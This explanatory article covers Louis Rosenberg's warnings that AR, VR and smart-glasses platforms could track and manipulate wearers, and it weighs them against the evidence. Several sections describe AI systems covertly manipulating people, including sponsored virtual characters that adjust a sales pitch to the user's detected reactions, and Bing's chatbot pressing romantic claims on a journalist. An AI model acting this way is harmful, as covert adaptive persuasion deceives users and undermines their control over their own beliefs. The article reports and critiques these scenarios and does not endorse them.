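# Louis Rosenberg on the metaverse, augmented reality, privacy and behavioral manipulation

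## What did Louis Rosenberg warn that immersive technology could do?

Louis Rosenberg is an engineer who built an early augmented reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in 1992. Since 2021 he has warned, in magazine columns, conference papers and a book chapter, that companies could use the same technology to manipulate the people who wear it. A company that runs an immersive platform can track where each user goes and looks, and it controls part of what that user sees. Rosenberg fears that advertisers and political groups would pay for access to both. Rosenberg, who founded the VR company Immersion in 1993 and the AR company Outland Research in 2004, does not oppose the technology and still expects AR to help surgeons and construction workers in their jobs.

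*Regulation of the Metaverse* (Rosenberg, 2022) defines most of the terms needed to understand his warnings. Virtual reality (VR) replaces a person's real surroundings with a simulated environment experienced in the first person. Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual content fixed in position within the real surroundings, so that a virtual cup stays on a real table while the viewer walks around it. A metaverse is a persistent immersive world, virtual or augmented, that many users share at once. Smart glasses carry cameras, microphones or a small display and may show a line of text in the corner of the wearer's view, but they do not blend virtual objects into the scene. Much of what follows depends on the difference between smart glasses and AR.

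### The Virtual Fixtures project

Rosenberg began the Air Force work in 1991, as a doctoral student at Stanford who also did research part-time at NASA. Rosenberg (2022) recalls in *How a parachute accident helped jump-start augmented reality* that the VR of the day made him feel shut in, and that he wanted to put virtual objects into the real world instead. He salvaged his cameras from the wreckage of a failed parachute test, the accident in the title. He pitched the idea by comparing it to a ruler, which lets a person draw a straight line faster, better and with less thought than drawing freehand. A virtual ruler could give the same help, and could also do things a metal one can't, such as sink into a patient's body and stop a surgeon's scalpel at a chosen depth. He named such guides virtual fixtures.

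The first results appear in an Air Force report by Rosenberg (1992), *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*. Eight subjects each wore an upper-body exoskeleton and looked through magnifying optics at a video image of a pegboard. The board was behind them on the far side of the laboratory, though it seemed to be within arm's reach. A robot arm at the board copied the movements of their right hand as they tried to move a peg from one hole to another as fast as possible.

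Psychologists have a standard way to score this task, which goes back to Paul Fitts in 1954. The difficulty of a move, in bits, is

$$ID=\log_2\frac{2A}{W}$$

where *A* is the distance between the holes and *W* is the clearance, the diameter of the hole minus that of the peg. Longer moves and tighter fits are harder. Dividing the difficulty by the time a person takes gives an index of performance in bits per second, which lets an experimenter compare easy and hard moves on one scale.

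Subjects could feel the early fixtures and, in two of the eight designs, hear them, but they could not see them, so the fixtures were not much like AR as people now picture it. For the surfaces, Rosenberg used lubricated acrylic sheets rather than computer simulations because he did not want the motors of the time to spoil the test. He set the sheets in front of the subject, out of sight, where the exoskeleton would bump into them. Only the sounds came from a computer. The best design combined funnel-shaped guides with a tone that changed as the peg approached the target hole. Rosenberg reports that for six subjects who used it, average time fell from 1,541 to 915 milliseconds and the index of performance rose by 70%.

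Rosenberg now usually cites a larger number. In the parachute essay, he reports gains of more than 100% from surfaces that seemed to attract the peg like a magnet. Acrylic could not produce that effect, so the number presumably comes from a later prototype in the three-year project. The baseline for the 1992 gain, at least, was a person steering a robot with no touch feedback from it, which left a lot of room for improvement.

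A less quoted result from 1992 is more relevant to his later worries. The simplest fixture was a flat horizontal surface that kept the subject's hand level with the holes. Subjects worked 19% faster with it, even though software already held the robot at that level whatever the hand did. Rosenberg concluded that an overlay can improve performance by simplifying how a person perceives a task, even when the task itself stays the same. He also imagined fixtures that would act as "visual filters to block particular distractions", which at the time he meant as a help to the operator.

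Rosenberg describes Virtual Fixtures as the first interactive AR system, one in which users could handle real and virtual objects together. The word "interactive" matters because others also have claims to a first in AR. Scientific American credits the computer graphics pioneer Ivan Sutherland and his students with building the first AR system in the 1960s. The engineer Ronald Azuma claims the first that "worked", meaning that the real and the virtual stayed aligned while the viewer moved.

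### Why a virtual object can seem real

Rosenberg distinguishes AR from smart glasses by a process in the brain called distal attribution, a concept from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli become sensations. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2025) gives the example of a hiker who puts a walking stick down one step ahead and feels it sink into mud. The nerves that fire are in the hiker's arm, but the brain attributes the softness to the ground at the far end of the stick rather than to the stick itself. It then updates its model of the path and adjusts the next step.

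In what Rosenberg calls "true" AR, the brain places virtual objects in the same mental model as the real furniture. A film projected on a wall does not have this effect. It may show people in an adjacent room, but viewers don't come to believe that the wall has opened up. Rosenberg puts smart glasses in the same class as the film because they annotate a person's view without changing the person's mental model of the world.

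From the Air Force experiments Rosenberg derives four conditions for a virtual object to pass as real:

- Real and virtual objects must line up in three dimensions, to within the limits of human perception.
- The user must be able to interact naturally with both.
- Real and virtual objects must affect one another in believable ways.
- Sight, sound, touch and the sense of where one's limbs are must stay in step.

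The last condition is strict, because Rosenberg writes that a delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between the senses could stop people from accepting an object as part of the room. The number goes back to an experiment he published in 1994. According to a second-hand summary of his work from that year in *The Effect of Force Feedback on Video Gamers’ Performance*, he tested 20 subjects and found that touch and sound could be as much as 100 milliseconds apart before anyone noticed a distortion in a virtual wall. Both figures are around a tenth of a second, and perhaps they measure different things, since an object might start to feel less real before anyone can point to a lag.

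The illusion can also break easily in other situations, for example when a user sets a virtual book down on a real desk. If the book sinks into the wood, the illusion fails. If the software stops the book at the surface, the user's hand may already be lower than the book appears to be, so what the user sees conflicts with where their hand feels. One remedy is a brief jolt of touch at the moment of contact, which can mask the conflict.

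None of the four conditions concerns picture quality, which Rosenberg thinks matters much less than consistency. A dark room feels as real as a bright one, even if a person can barely make out the furniture, but it stops feeling real at once if their leg passes straight through the table. In *Perceptual Design of a Virtual Rigid Surface Contact*, a study of touch that supports this view, Rosenberg (1993) had seven subjects push a motorised joystick against various simulated walls and rate how wall-like each one felt. The walls could be convincing with far less stiffness than a physical model of a wall would require, as long as they had the few features that people use to recognise a wall. He compared this to the way a good sketch of a cube can represent it better than a poor photograph.

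This matters for Rosenberg's warnings because a platform would not need photorealistic graphics to put something believable on a street. It would still need precise alignment and very quick response, which are hard to achieve in a pair of glasses. But the evidence comes from small laboratory studies, largely of touch, in which the people using the joystick knew they were pushing against a simulation. The experiments did not test whether pedestrians would mistake a virtual stranger for a real one.

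### The street scenes of 2021

Rosenberg presented his concerns to a general audience in a November 2021 Big Think column, *Metaverse*. It describes a walk through an ordinary town where everyone wears AR glasses and sees information bubbles floating over strangers' heads. The bubbles may begin innocently, as a way for people to share their hobbies. Then third parties pay to add a layer, visible only to some, that tags passers-by with words like "Alcoholic", "Immigrant", "Atheist", "Democrat" or "Republican". The people tagged may not know the labels are there.

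A shop assistant sees each customer's spending habits, car, house size and annual income. Some wearers have chosen not to see homelessness, so their glasses hide shelters and soup kitchens behind virtual walls. Others block out fertility clinics or gun stores. Families who cannot afford the hardware cannot see important content around them.

Rosenberg sees the loss of a common world in all these scenes. People already get different news on their phones, but they can put the phones down and meet in a public place that looks the same to everyone. With AR, two neighbours could walk down the same street and come away with opposite beliefs about the people who live there.

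Rosenberg says people won't respond by taking the glasses off. Once shops, employers and friends rely on the virtual layer, going without it would put a person at a disadvantage "socially, economically, and intellectually", and wearing the glasses would feel about as optional as having internet access. Much of his argument depends on this claim, because if people were free to stop using the glasses, the labels and walls would just be unpleasant features they could avoid.

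In the column, Rosenberg worries about the "legitimate uses of AR by the powerful platform providers" rather than hackers and other "bad actors". In his view, the technology industry already manipulates people and calls it marketing, so the outcome he fears would not require anyone to break into a system or break the law. Better security would therefore not help much, because a perfectly secure platform could still sell the AR layer over a stranger's head.

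In December 2021 Rosenberg summarized the danger as "three M's", meaning that platforms would monitor, manipulate and monetize their users. *Regulation of the Metaverse*, from March 2022, explains more clearly how the three are connected. To monitor people, a platform would record where they walk, what they look at and for how long, and whether they slow down in front of a shop. It would also read their faces and voices. To manipulate them, it would change what they come across. Platforms would do this to make money. Rosenberg argues that people have been unwilling to pay for social media, so the companies sell access to their users instead, and he expects immersive platforms to do the same.

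His main example of manipulation is virtual product placement, in which a sponsor pays to have an object, person or event inserted into a user's surroundings as if it belonged there. A pedestrian might pass a stranger drinking a particular soft drink, or notice a certain brand in a shop window. In an example from the later chapter, a sports fan sees somebody walk by in a jersey of the fan's favourite team that advertises a bar a few blocks ahead. Other people on the same pavement don't see the jersey, or see something aimed at them instead.

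Rosenberg thinks this would work better than an ordinary advertisement because people generally know when they are looking at an ad on a screen and discount it, but they wouldn't discount a man in a jersey whom they took for a passer-by. Unlike a pop-up, then, the tactic depends on distal attribution, and if the virtual man flickers or slides along the pavement, people will recognize him as an ad. Rosenberg also expects simulated people to start conversations on behalf of sponsors, and he would require placed products to look different from real ones.

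### What people had bought by late 2026

All of this depends on people wearing the devices, and Rosenberg has been too optimistic about that before. After the Air Force project, he was convinced that immersive technology would go mainstream by the end of the 1990s. In the parachute essay he admits he was wrong, then predicts, "at the risk of being wrong again", that VR and AR will be an important part of most people's lives by the end of the 2020s and that AR will replace the phone as the main way into digital content by the early 2030s. In his 2025 chapter, he suggests that the phone could lose its place within five years, or by about 2030.

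That date has not arrived, but another forecast he cited has reached its target year. His March 2022 paper cited a prediction by the research firm Gartner (2022) that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. Gartner included access through any device, "from tablets to head-mounted displays", whereas Rosenberg's definition requires an immersive world seen in the first person. Device sales therefore cannot settle Gartner's prediction on its own terms. On Rosenberg's terms, it has failed by an enormous margin. A quarter of humanity is about two billion people. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80%*. Most glasses of that sort are not immersive. VR headsets are, but their shipments fell 17% in the first quarter compared with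 a year earlier, according to TechNews' *智慧眼鏡需求大漲* (2026).

People have been buying smart glasses in fast-growing numbers. Ubrani (2026), in *Smart Glasses Surge*, reports that about 2.25 million pairs without a display shipped in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, found for the research firm Counterpoint that shipments of AI glasses in the first half of the year were up 263% on the year before, and that 96% of them had no display. If that share also holds for Omdia's count (a rough assumption, since the two firms may define the category differently), fewer than 200,000 of the pairs shipped worldwide in those six months had a display. Counterpoint's figures for AR glasses rose even faster, by 449%, though Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*,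 notes that they started from a low base.

The best AR glasses of 2026 also fall short of the street scenes. In September, the reviewer Pero (2026) tried Specs, the first AR glasses for the general public from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. In *Snap Specs Hands-On*, he enjoyed a football drill that had him dribble through virtual arrows, and found the image visible indoors and out. But virtual content appears only within a window 51 degrees wide, compared with 110 degrees for Meta's Quest 3 headset, so he kept losing his pieces in a game of dominoes. A screen that he set to follow him blurred as he walked. At 132 grams, the glasses were comfortable enough for him to wear in short bursts but not all day. Rosenberg's own examples of consumer devices that achieve true AR, the Quest 3 and Apple's Vision Pro, are far bulkier headsets.

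In 2026, wearers face pressure to take smart glasses off rather than keep them on. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that some schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban them because other people do not want to be recorded. The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly told attendees with prescription smart glasses to bring other eyewear. Rosenberg's claim concerns a time when the world is full of content that only glasses reveal, so these bans do not refute it. They show that this time has not come, and that bystanders have some say in whether it does.

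The scenes in the column do not all need the same hardware. To label a stranger, a device needs a camera, a way to identify the person, and somewhere to display a word, which does not have to float over the person's head. Meta's Ray-Ban Display has a 600-by-600-pixel screen in the corner of one lens, which could easily fit "Immigrant". The customer's income could appear there too, or on the till. These two scenes need only smart glasses, and the obstacles to them are access to data and permission to use it.

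Hiding a shelter is much harder. The false wall has to cover the whole building, line up with it, and stay in place as the wearer walks past. With a 51-degree field of view, the real shelter would show around the edges, and transparent lenses would also let some of its light through the wall. A headset that shows its wearer the world through cameras could hide the shelter, because it can replace any part of the picture, but few people wear one on a walk. The product placement Rosenberg describes, in which the wearer takes a virtual stranger to be real, also needs true AR, but a cruder form does not. The cheapest Meta Ray-Bans in the September 2026 line-up that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* cost $349 and have no camera, but a voice in the wearer's ear could still recommend the sports bar.

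## What can a headset or a pair of glasses learn about its wearer?

A company has to know something about its wearers to decide which of them should hear about the sports bar. Rosenberg claims that it can use a headset or glasses to learn what they do, what they feel and who they are.

In his 2022 paper on regulation, Rosenberg expects platforms to track people's route, pace and gaze, as well as which objects they pick up and how long they hold them. He includes goods in physical shops, and points out that his Air Force system was already tracking how people handled real objects in 1992.

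*The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (Rosenberg, 2023) lists more signs of emotion. Besides faces, voices and posture, it includes pupil size, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and the pattern of blood flow in the face. Rosenberg thinks software can also pick up "micro-expressions", movements too quick or faint for a human observer to notice, so he disagrees with people who say a headset detects only what anyone standing nearby could see. He argues that a platform that kept such readings for months or years could build a model of each person to predict how they will react to something new.

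The 2022 paper assumes that a platform already has a file on each user, including their hobbies and probably their shopping history. In 2023 Rosenberg co-wrote studies of a harder case, in which somebody tries to recognise an anonymous user from movement alone.

### Why some tracking has to stay on

A VR headset draws the scene from the wearer's point of view, so it has to measure where the head is and which way it is facing, usually 60 to 144 times a second. It does the same for each hand. The head and each hand take three numbers for position and four for orientation, so each measurement has 21 numbers. In a shared world, the headset also sends these numbers through a server to other people's devices, which use them to draw the wearer's avatar.

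*Truth in Motion* (Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) contrasts VR with phones. A phone owner can give a map app access to their location but not their contacts. In VR, every app uses the same stream of motion data, and once that data reaches a server, nobody can easily check what happens to it.

Rosenberg accepts that it "may be impossible to prevent this level of monitoring". He would therefore let a platform use the data for as long as the scene requires, but not store it. However, not all the monitoring he lists is technically necessary. A headset can draw a convincing table without measuring the wearer's pulse or guessing their mood. Eye tracking can save computing power by letting the headset draw sharply only where the wearer is looking, but many headsets do without it. Manufacturers could leave out most of the emotional monitoring without making the scene less convincing.

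### Recognising people by how they move

The best-known evidence on whether a headset can identify its wearer comes from Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice flying blocks with two virtual swords in time to music. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses about 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. Rosenberg is the sixth of its seven authors. The players had uploaded the recordings themselves to a public leaderboard, which uses them to check scores.

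The researchers took two-second samples, each covering the second before a sword hits a block and the second after. For each second, they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each of the 21 numbers, which gives 105 features. The two seconds together give 210 features, and 22 facts about the block and the cut bring the total to 232 per sample. They trained their software on 150 samples per player, or five minutes of movement, and tested it on other sessions, almost always from a different day.

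A single classifier for everyone would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so the researchers trained ten smaller ones on about 5,500 players each. They then reshuffled the players, trained ten more, and combined the predictions. Five more classifiers separated players that the others tended to confuse.

| Length of recording | Correct player named |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.5% |
| 10 seconds | 73.2% |
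| 60 seconds | 92.8% |
| 100 seconds | 94.3% |

A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time. Height and arm length explain only part of the success. Telling *N* people apart takes log₂ *N* bits of information, or about 15.8 bits for 55,541 players. The researchers estimate that the eight most useful features, nearly all of them proxies for body size, supplied about 12 bits, enough to tell about 4,000 people apart, so the rest had to come from how people moved.

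However, every player in the test was also in the training data, and the software could not label a player as unknown. Picking one person out of eight billion would take about 33 bits of information, so the study does not show that two seconds of movement can identify a stranger. The players were also enthusiasts repeating a practised stroke. The software recognised those with 100 or more recordings over 99.5% of the time, and did much worse on those with five or fewer.

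Rosenberg described the result in a February 2023 VentureBeat column, *New research suggests that privacy in the metaverse might be impossible*. He noted that many fingerprint scanners may be unable to pick one person out of 1,500, and suggested that the swing of a virtual sword may identify someone better than their fingerprint does. He then imagined shoppers being identified when they take an object off a virtual shelf. The study did not test shopping, and few people have practised taking things off a shelf as intensively as these players had practised Beat Saber. The column calls Rosenberg an adviser to the team and does not mention that he co-wrote the study.

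Everyday movement also identifies people, but less reliably. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, used recordings of 183 people who met in VR for a weekly class, with group discussions and building exercises. They trained a model on the first six weeks and tested it on the last two. Its accuracy was 49% with about five minutes of movement and 78% with two full sessions. There were 183 possible matches, compared with 55,541 in the Beat Saber study. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew from one week to seven.

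*Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites one team that reached 78.5% accuracy across five VR games and another whose accuracy dropped from 86% to 71% over time. In the paper's own test, 71 people played Half-Life: Alyx, in which players walk, fight and solve puzzles, and the models again did better with more movement data. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) describes a model, trained on players of the same game, that also worked on different people doing different tasks with different headsets. That weakens the objection about the closed list, because a snoop would not have to train a new model for every new group of targets.

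A company doesn't need motion data to identify a customer who has logged in, but the data matters when people want to keep their accounts separate. *Truth in Motion* gives the example of a public figure who holds work meetings in VR, plays rowdy games under another name in the evening, and later uses a third account for adult content. Anyone who can record all three avatars, which could include other users, might be able to link them by their movements.

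### Hiding how you move

In *Truth in Motion*, Nair and colleagues also report on MetaGuard, a plug-in that adds random noise to measurements such as height and wingspan. It cut the share of Beat Saber players who could be identified from nearly 95% to under 5%. But later that year, in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a stronger model that recognised up to 96% of players using MetaGuard, because the plug-in did not alter their hand rotations.

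Their replacement uses one network that recognises the action and another that recognises the person. A third network learns to alter the movement so that the person looks like somebody else but the action stays the same. In a test with 1,000 players, none of the three identification models they tried was right more than 4% of the time. The masking made movements less precise, changing the distance between a cut and the centre of a block by 6.5 centimetres on average. This hardly affected scores, but it would make the method unsuitable for remote surgery. The researchers trained and tested the method only on Beat Saber.

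Rosenberg also co-authored this paper, but its method doesn't protect players from the headset's maker, the company he worries about most. It alters the data after the headset has measured them, so it can hide a player only from game servers and other players. In *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) found the same gap across the field. Of 50 papers on defences, only three described methods meant to work before the sensor takes its measurements, for instance by changing a person's gait with different footwear.

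### Guessing age, income and health

For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023), Nair, Rack and colleagues surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and tried to predict their answers from recordings of their games. Rosenberg is the tenth of eleven authors. The team turned 50 attributes into two-way choices, such as old or young, and tested equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score 50%. For attributes like height, they usually left out people in the middle, which makes the task easier.

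| Attribute | Correct, per player |
|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% |
| Country | 81.7% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Income | 68.8% |
| Handedness | 66.0% |
| Substance use | 64.0% |
| Sex | 63.0% |
| Physical disability | 62.0% |
| Political orientation | 58.0% |
| Colour blindness | 52.0% |

From recordings of a game about slicing blocks, the software beat chance on 41 of the 50 attributes. But most of its guesses about sensitive attributes were poor, even with 100 recordings of each player. From a single recording, it got a player's sex right 56.5% of the time. The software may also have inferred some attributes indirectly. Marital status, for example, is correlated with age, and age affects how people move.

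Rosenberg has overstated these abilities. In his February column, he wrote that motion data can "accurately infer" height, handedness and gender, but the later figures support this only for height. *Truth in Motion* says that disabilities "could clearly be discerned", but the scores were 62% for physical disabilities and 63% for mental ones.

Such scores would look worse outside a balanced test. Suppose 100 people in a crowd of 1,000 have a disability, and the software is right 62% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It will flag 62 of the 100, but also 342 of the other 900, so about 85% of the people it flags will have no disability. An advertiser might still make money from guesses like that across millions of users, but a label reading "Alcoholic" over a stranger's head would usually be wrong if motion were the only evidence.

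Software can learn more about people when it also controls what they encounter. The same Berkeley team built a VR escape room whose puzzles secretly tested the players. Within a few minutes, the team worked out more than 25 attributes of the 50 participants, also using microphones and cameras. Rosenberg tried the escape room himself, and in VentureBeat's *Going incognito* he describes solving puzzles of memory and movement while the researchers profiled him.

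### Can a device read feelings?

None of the 50 attributes was a passing emotion, and researchers studying headset privacy have barely tested whether such emotions can be detected. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 dealt with recognizing people. Seven dealt with emotion, attention or other mental states, and only one used facial movements. Only three tried to predict behavior, intentions or preferences, which are probably what an advertiser would most like to know.

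Psychologists have studied faces extensively outside VR, but they disagree about what the research means. One tradition, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that a few basic emotions have expressions that people everywhere share. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also found that expressions vary a good deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and that a scowl often means something other than anger. One of the five, Aleix Martinez, also co-wrote the study of facial colour that Rosenberg cites as evidence that AI can detect emotion from blood flow.

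Better AI may not resolve whether software can read emotions from faces. Software trained on photographs labelled "angry" learns which faces people call angry, and it can become excellent at that without detecting what anyone in the photographs felt. Researchers can check a guess about age against a date of birth, but they have little besides the person's own account to check a guess about a feeling.

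Pupil size and vital signs avoid the problem of posed expressions, but they can be hard to interpret. Climbing stairs raises the heart rate, and pupils widen in dim light as well as with interest, though a VR headset could correct for the light because it produces most of what reaches the eye. A high reading may show that the wearer reacted to something without showing whether they liked it.

Rosenberg overstates when he writes that platforms will know how users react emotionally. His fear of manipulation depends less on platforms reading emotions accurately, because a system can adjust a sales pitch using any signal that helps it predict the user's next response, even if it mislabels the emotion. Inaccurate readings could also do harm if a platform stored them as facts about a person.

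### Sensors on sale in 2026

Most devices can't measure everything on Rosenberg's list. His example of a headset that tracks both eyes and face was Meta's Quest Pro, which Meta has since stopped selling, and the cheaper Quest 3 tracks neither. Apple's Vision Pro has eye tracking, microphones and a laser scanner that maps the room. Measuring heart rate generally requires another device. The researchers who recorded the Half-Life: Alyx players had to add a wristband and a chest strap, and Rosenberg expects such data to come from smartwatches and earbuds.

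Ordinary smart glasses measure still less of the wearer's body. They don't track both hands in three dimensions as a VR system does, so the Beat Saber results don't directly apply to them. But most have a camera, which records a lot about the wearer even though it points away from them. According to *EgoPrivacy* (2025), the wearer's hands can reveal their gender, race and age, and the background can reveal their location. Somebody could also identify the wearer by matching the video with other footage in which they appear.

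Researchers are working on the missing sensors. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, cites work on glasses that identify their wearer with sound and others that recognise emotion from the face. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (2025) describes software that detects when a wearer is reading. The software can use eye movements alone or combine them with a patch covering 0.2% of the camera's picture. It runs entirely on the glasses, so the data need not leave them. The paper warns that eye movements can reveal interests and even emotional states, but it does not test this.

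In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper revealed that contractors in Kenya were viewing footage from Meta's glasses. Rosenberg had concentrated on software that profiles the wearer. This scandal involved much simpler technology, with people watching the recordings, and it also harmed bystanders who had never worn the glasses. Rosenberg's distinction between sensing and storing still applies, because the contractors could not have watched a recording that never left the glasses.

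## How would tracking become manipulation, and why did his warning turn to AI?

A platform could record everything its users do without changing their minds. Rosenberg uses control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal, to explain how tracking would become manipulation. He thought policymakers were treating the metaverse as a 3D version of social media, and he wanted a more rigorous way to show them the difference.

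### From a thermostat to a sponsor

His starting point is a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual temperature, and the thermostat acts on the gap between them, which engineers call the measured error:

$$e=r-y$$

Here *r* is the goal and *y* is the measurement. If the goal is 20 degrees and the house is at 17, the error is 3 degrees and the heater turns on. In this feedback loop, the thermometer takes another reading as the house warms, and the heater turns off once the error reaches zero.

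In his 2023 paper on targeted persuasion, Rosenberg keeps the diagram and swaps the parts:

| Part of the loop | In a house | On an immersive platform |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chosen temperature | What a sponsor wants the user to buy or believe |
| System | The house | The user |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Cameras, microphones, motion and eye trackers |
| Measured error | Degrees from the goal | Gap between what the sponsor wants and what the user seems to be doing |
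| Controller | Thermostat | AI that chooses what the user sees and hears next |

In Rosenberg's version, the system controls the user instead of the house, and a stranger sets the goal instead of the homeowner who lives there.

Social media companies also track and target people, but Rosenberg compares their campaigns to buckshot fired at a group. A feedback loop would work on one person at a time and correct itself from moment to moment. He overstates the contrast, since short-video apps already choose the next clip partly by how long someone watched the last one.

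The thermostat analogy also makes persuasion look easier than it is. A thermostat can measure the temperature it controls, but no sensor measures belief. A platform would have to rely on indirect signs such as gaze, or wait for a purchase, which reveals little about which sentence worked. A sales pitch can also put people off, whereas a heater always warms a house. The controller therefore needs to predict how each person will react, which is why stored profiles matter so much to Rosenberg.

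### The couple at the next table

In the 2023 paper, a user sits in a virtual coffeehouse. Software creates a couple at a nearby table and chooses their age, ethnicity, clothes and way of speaking to suit that user. The couple, whom the user takes for other customers, chat within earshot about how pleased they are with their new car. They say more about performance if the user's pupils widen at the mention of horsepower, and stop talking about self-driving if the user's blood pressure rises when it comes up.

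By the 2025 chapter, Rosenberg had moved the scene to an ordinary coffeehouse and given the listener AR glasses. The couple now appear while the listener is looking away, and they begin with small talk. They turn to the car only once the software detects a sign of attention, perhaps a slight smile at a joke. If the listener's attention fades while they discuss the sound system, they change the subject. The listener says nothing, but his reactions, which he may not be aware of, steer the conversation.

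Wider pupils and higher blood pressure can both be signs of excitement, but the 2023 version treats the first as interest and the second as dislike without explaining how the software would distinguish the two reactions. The changes of subject in the 2025 version require only measuring attention.

From this example Rosenberg derives what he calls the AI manipulation problem. It arises when an AI system sets up a feedback loop around a person and performs four steps:

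1. It tries to influence the person.
2. It detects how the person reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats these steps to achieve its influence objective.

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, remarks that people usually just call this a conversation. The definition is too broad, because a good teacher goes through the same four steps, and so does a friend who talks someone out of driving home drunk. The steps describe persuasion that adapts to its target, and they don't require deceit. The coffeehouse scene is objectionable because the couple are fake and the listener doesn't know that a car company is paying for them.

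Rosenberg's wider concern is epistemic agency, a person's control over their own beliefs. A platform that can sell a car this way could use the same loop to spread propaganda, and he argues that democracy suffers when many citizens lose that control.

### From avatars to earbuds

In his first metaverse warnings, Rosenberg described simulated people who would approach users. In his papers they became "virtual spokespersons", AI-controlled characters that promote a sponsor's message in conversation. *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film he uses to explain the idea, shows a family in a restaurant wearing AI glasses. The husband, wife and son each see a different waiter, designed to appeal to that person, and the waiter reads their faces as it talks them into ordering more.

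When Rosenberg began writing about these characters, software could not yet converse well enough for the job. ChatGPT changed that in late 2022. For the coffeehouse paper, he asked it how to persuade someone to buy a Tesla Model 3, and it suggested the usual selling points of performance, fuel savings and the charging network. Rosenberg argued that a later system could produce the pitch instantly and tailor it to a particular customer.

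*The Manipulation Problem*, which he presented at a workshop in April 2023, uses the same control diagram without the immersive world. The controller is now a chatbot or a talking face on a screen, and the sensors are a webcam and microphone. Eight days later, in a VentureBeat column, he argued that most experts were worrying about the wrong feature of generative AI. He thought a new medium that could talk back was a greater danger than job losses or fake articles, which he considered manageable. For example, someone might ask a website about the weather and get a forecast with a sponsor's message worked into it.

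He also thought manipulation could arise without a sponsor. In February 2023 he wrote in Big Think about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and argued when Roose said he was married. Rosenberg guessed that it was imitating the romance novels in its training data. The example fits his own definition of manipulation poorly, because the chatbot had no evident objective beyond the conversation. The exchange upset Roose, who closed the browser and slept badly, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can persuade someone.

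Rosenberg next considered wearable chatbots, which would see and hear what their wearers do and offer unprompted advice through earbuds. He calls the resulting world the "Whisperverse", and in another VentureBeat column he predicted that ears would become the most efficient channel for AI-powered influence.

The manipulation in this version of the warning requires only a voice, which ordinary smart glasses can already provide. The deception is also different, because the wearer knows that the voice is artificial and may have come to trust it, but cannot tell whether a suggestion to try a restaurant is help or an advertisement.

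In a January essay, Rosenberg (2026) argues that people should stop calling body-worn AI a tool. A tool, such as a bicycle, amplifies human effort while the user stays in control. He calls body-worn AI a "prosthetic" because it also sends output back to the person, forming a loop between them. He says it may then be unclear whether the user, the AI assistant or the company behind it is in control.

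By that test, a satnav is also a prosthetic. It tracks the driver, gives an instruction, detects a missed turn and gives a new instruction. Most drivers don't mind, because they chose the destination. They would mind if a petrol company had paid to send them past its pumps, even though the satnav would work the same way. So the distinction explains how a device could influence its wearer continuously, but the danger depends on whose goal the device serves.

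### The advertisement that talked back

Rosenberg was interested in persuasive machines before he began warning about the metaverse. In June 2005 he filed a provisional patent application for advertisements that hold a conversation, and the full version followed in March 2006. *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (Rosenberg, 2006) addressed sponsors' problem of viewers skipping commercials or leaving the room. It proposed paying people to chat with an automated agent about a product. They would earn units to spend on films, television or music.

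The agent could be a voice or an animated character on a home computer, a set-top box or a phone. It would adapt its pitch to a profile that might include the user's politics, temperament, medical conditions and "intelligence level". An elderly man from rural Texas might hear a slow male voice with a Texas accent. The agent would praise a car's air conditioning to someone in Florida and its handling in snow to someone in Canada. If a certain accent or "conversing strategy" kept someone talking, the system would record that in the profile and use that approach more often.

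Cameras could also check that the user was paying attention. In one version, a timer counts towards the reward only while the user responds appropriately, for example by looking at a picture when the agent mentions it or smiling at a joke.

The patent application already contains much of the coffeehouse scenario, including the car. But the people in the application know they are talking to an advertisement, can see in advance how much they might earn, and can leave whenever they like. Their expressions mainly affect their reward, whereas in the coffeehouse they determine what the couple say next. Rosenberg cites the application in *The Manipulation Problem*. By January 2026 he was suggesting that it might be best for governments to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

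He was worried about AI and manipulation by 2016, again without mentioning the metaverse. That March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol in four games out of five. In *Reading Humanity*, published in Futurism the next month, Rosenberg argued that the program had really learned to play "the game of humans". It had trained on 30 million moves by expert players and could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. He asked readers to imagine somebody who could predict people that well while selling a product or pushing a political agenda.

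AlphaGo turned out to be weak evidence for this. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A program could therefore become strong at Go without studying people, but a system needs some evidence of how people respond to learn what persuades them.

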